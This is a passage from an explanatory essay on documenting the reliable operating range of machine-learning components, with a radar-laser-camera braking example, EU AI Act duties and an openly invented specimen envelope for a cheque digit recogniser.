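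In the framework's emergency-braking example, a simulated car measures the gap ahead with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the median of the three readings. The manufacturers guarantee the radar if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. If the radar and laser readings are both within half a metre of the true gap, the median is too, whatever the camera reports, because the median of three numbers lies between any two of them.

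In the 35% of simulated scenes where both guarantees applied, a proof could replace testing, so all the testing time could go to the other 65%. After eight hours, the framework had established that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% when it tested the whole system without using the guarantees. The researchers assumed the manufacturers' guarantees held rather than checking them on real sensors, so the example shows the benefit of a reliable envelope without showing how to obtain one.

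The example also shows why an envelope should describe behaviour outside its limits. Outside their guaranteed conditions, the simulated radar sometimes overestimates the gap, which could delay braking, and the laser sometimes underestimates it, which could cause needless braking. If both errors occur at once, the median is the camera's estimate. An integrator who knows this can concentrate on testing the camera in rain and snow behind narrow vehicles.

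### Duties under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these items for systems it classifies as high-risk, a category that probably doesn't include cheque readers. Article 13 requires instructions for use that give the system's intended purpose, its tested and expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. The instructions must also cover the system's expected lifetime, its maintenance and any changes the provider has planned.

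The article is less strict about inputs. The instructions must contain, "when appropriate", specifications for the input data "or any other relevant information" about the training, validation and test data. This wording seems to let a provider comply by describing the data sets, without specifying a range of permitted inputs that a caller can check. The article doesn't mention a membership test, sample sizes for each region or an assumed mix, though a provider could include them.

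The European Commission's *Article 26* will also require deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed. To the extent that they control the input data, they must also ensure the data are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. A bank, for example, controls its scanners but not its customers' pens, and it can judge whether its cheques are representative much more easily if the provider has stated the assumed mix.

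None of these duties applies yet, because a regulation in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products under Annex I. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that machinery will be handled separately, with the Commission able to add AI requirements to the existing machinery rules.

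Technical standards could make the duties more specific, but most are unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management. It gives the delay in preparing standards as one reason for the postponement.

### A specimen for the digit recogniser

The following envelope is an illustration. The product doesn't exist, and all the figures are invented.

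| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Digit recogniser 3.2 with preparation program 1.4 |
| Valid until | 30 June 2027, or any earlier change to the scanner or either program |
| Not characterized | Digits that touch, children's handwriting, deliberate alterations |
| Conditions | One digit per box; lines 0.3 to 1.5 mm wide; black or blue ink; plain or pale patterned paper |
| Joint limit | Lines thinner than 0.5 mm must be black |
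| Capture and processing | Scanner A or B at 300 dots per inch; the preparation program makes ink bright and paper dark, scales the digit to 20 by 20 pixels and centres it by its centre of gravity |
| Membership test | Supplied program; rejected 100 of 10,000 digits from inside the envelope (1%) |
| False admissions | 80 of 1,000 letters (8%); 210 of 1,000 crossed-out digits (21%); 0 of 1,000 blank boxes (below 0.3% with 95% confidence) |
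| Behaviour outside | Rejected images return "no reading"; outside images that pass the test return a digit, often with high confidence |

The second part gives the error on digits that pass the membership test. The shares come from an imagined sample of the bank's own cheques.

| Region | Assumed share | Errors in tests | Error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballpoint, plain paper | 70% | 15 of 30,000 | 0.05% | 0.08% |
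| Ballpoint, patterned paper | 20% | 12 of 10,000 | 0.12% | 0.19% |
| Felt-tip, plain paper | 9% | 15 of 3,000 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Felt-tip, patterned paper | 1% | 3 of 300 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

The average error under this mix is 0.7 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 0.12% + 0.09 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 1%, or about 0.11%.

To plan a day's work, the bank also has to know how often outside inputs arrive. Suppose it scans 100,000 boxes and 500 contain a letter. The membership test sends 995 digits and 460 letters to the clerks. The recogniser misreads about 112 of the remaining digits and reads all 40 remaining letters as digits. The bank should expect about 152 wrong readings, over a third more than it would expect from the error rate for digits alone.

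### Rejecting too much useful input

A strict envelope can exclude many inputs that the component could handle. Christensen and colleagues' method rejected about half of the legitimate test points, and the recogniser in the specimen might read many digits in green ink correctly.

The best boundary depends on the caller's costs. Suppose a clerk's reading costs 10 cents and a misread digit costs the bank 20 euros on average. Automatic reading is cheaper if the error rate is below 0.10/20, or 0.5%. Felt-tip digits on plain paper are right at that limit, and the bank would send those on patterned paper to a clerk. An office where a mistake costs only 2 euros would have a limit of 5% and let the recogniser read all four regions. Developers can serve both callers by publishing the error rate for each region and letting them draw their own boundaries.

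This doesn't work for green ink, because the error rate there is unknown. But the bank can have the recogniser read green digits and compare its answers with the clerk's, without using the recogniser's answers. Engineers call this shadow mode, and Herd and colleagues recommend it for collecting evidence. After 300 green digits without an error, the bank could claim an error rate of at most 1% for green ink and decide whether to include it in the envelope. The bank can therefore start with a strict envelope and widen it as results come in.

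The objection is stronger for a general language model, because people value it partly for tasks that nobody listed in advance. Refusing every task that has no measured error rate would make it much less useful. A caller who can check the answers, as mathematicians can with Lean, has good reason to try tasks outside the envelope. But a caller who needs a lease translated and can't check the result still has to know how reliable the translation is.

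### A document that nobody reads

A complete envelope with 200 cells would be long, and engineers may overlook a limit buried in it, like the one in the Ariane 5 documents. Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions to be both "concise" and "complete", which is difficult for a component with this many conditions.

Much of an envelope doesn't need a human reader, though. A program can stop at startup if the scanner or the version is wrong, and run the membership test on every image. It can also count the accepted digits in each region every month, recalculate Σ q_k e_k and warn the bank if the average exceeds the agreed limit. Zheng and colleagues propose machine-readable contracts, versioned together with the model, its training data and the evidence from use. The results for all 200 cells can then go into a data file, and the page for people needs to show only the main limits, the worst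 regions and the gaps.

A person still has to read the list of things nobody tested. A program can't check for children's handwriting unless somebody has built a detector for it, but the integrator may know that the bank offers accounts for children. The specimen therefore puts that list near the top.
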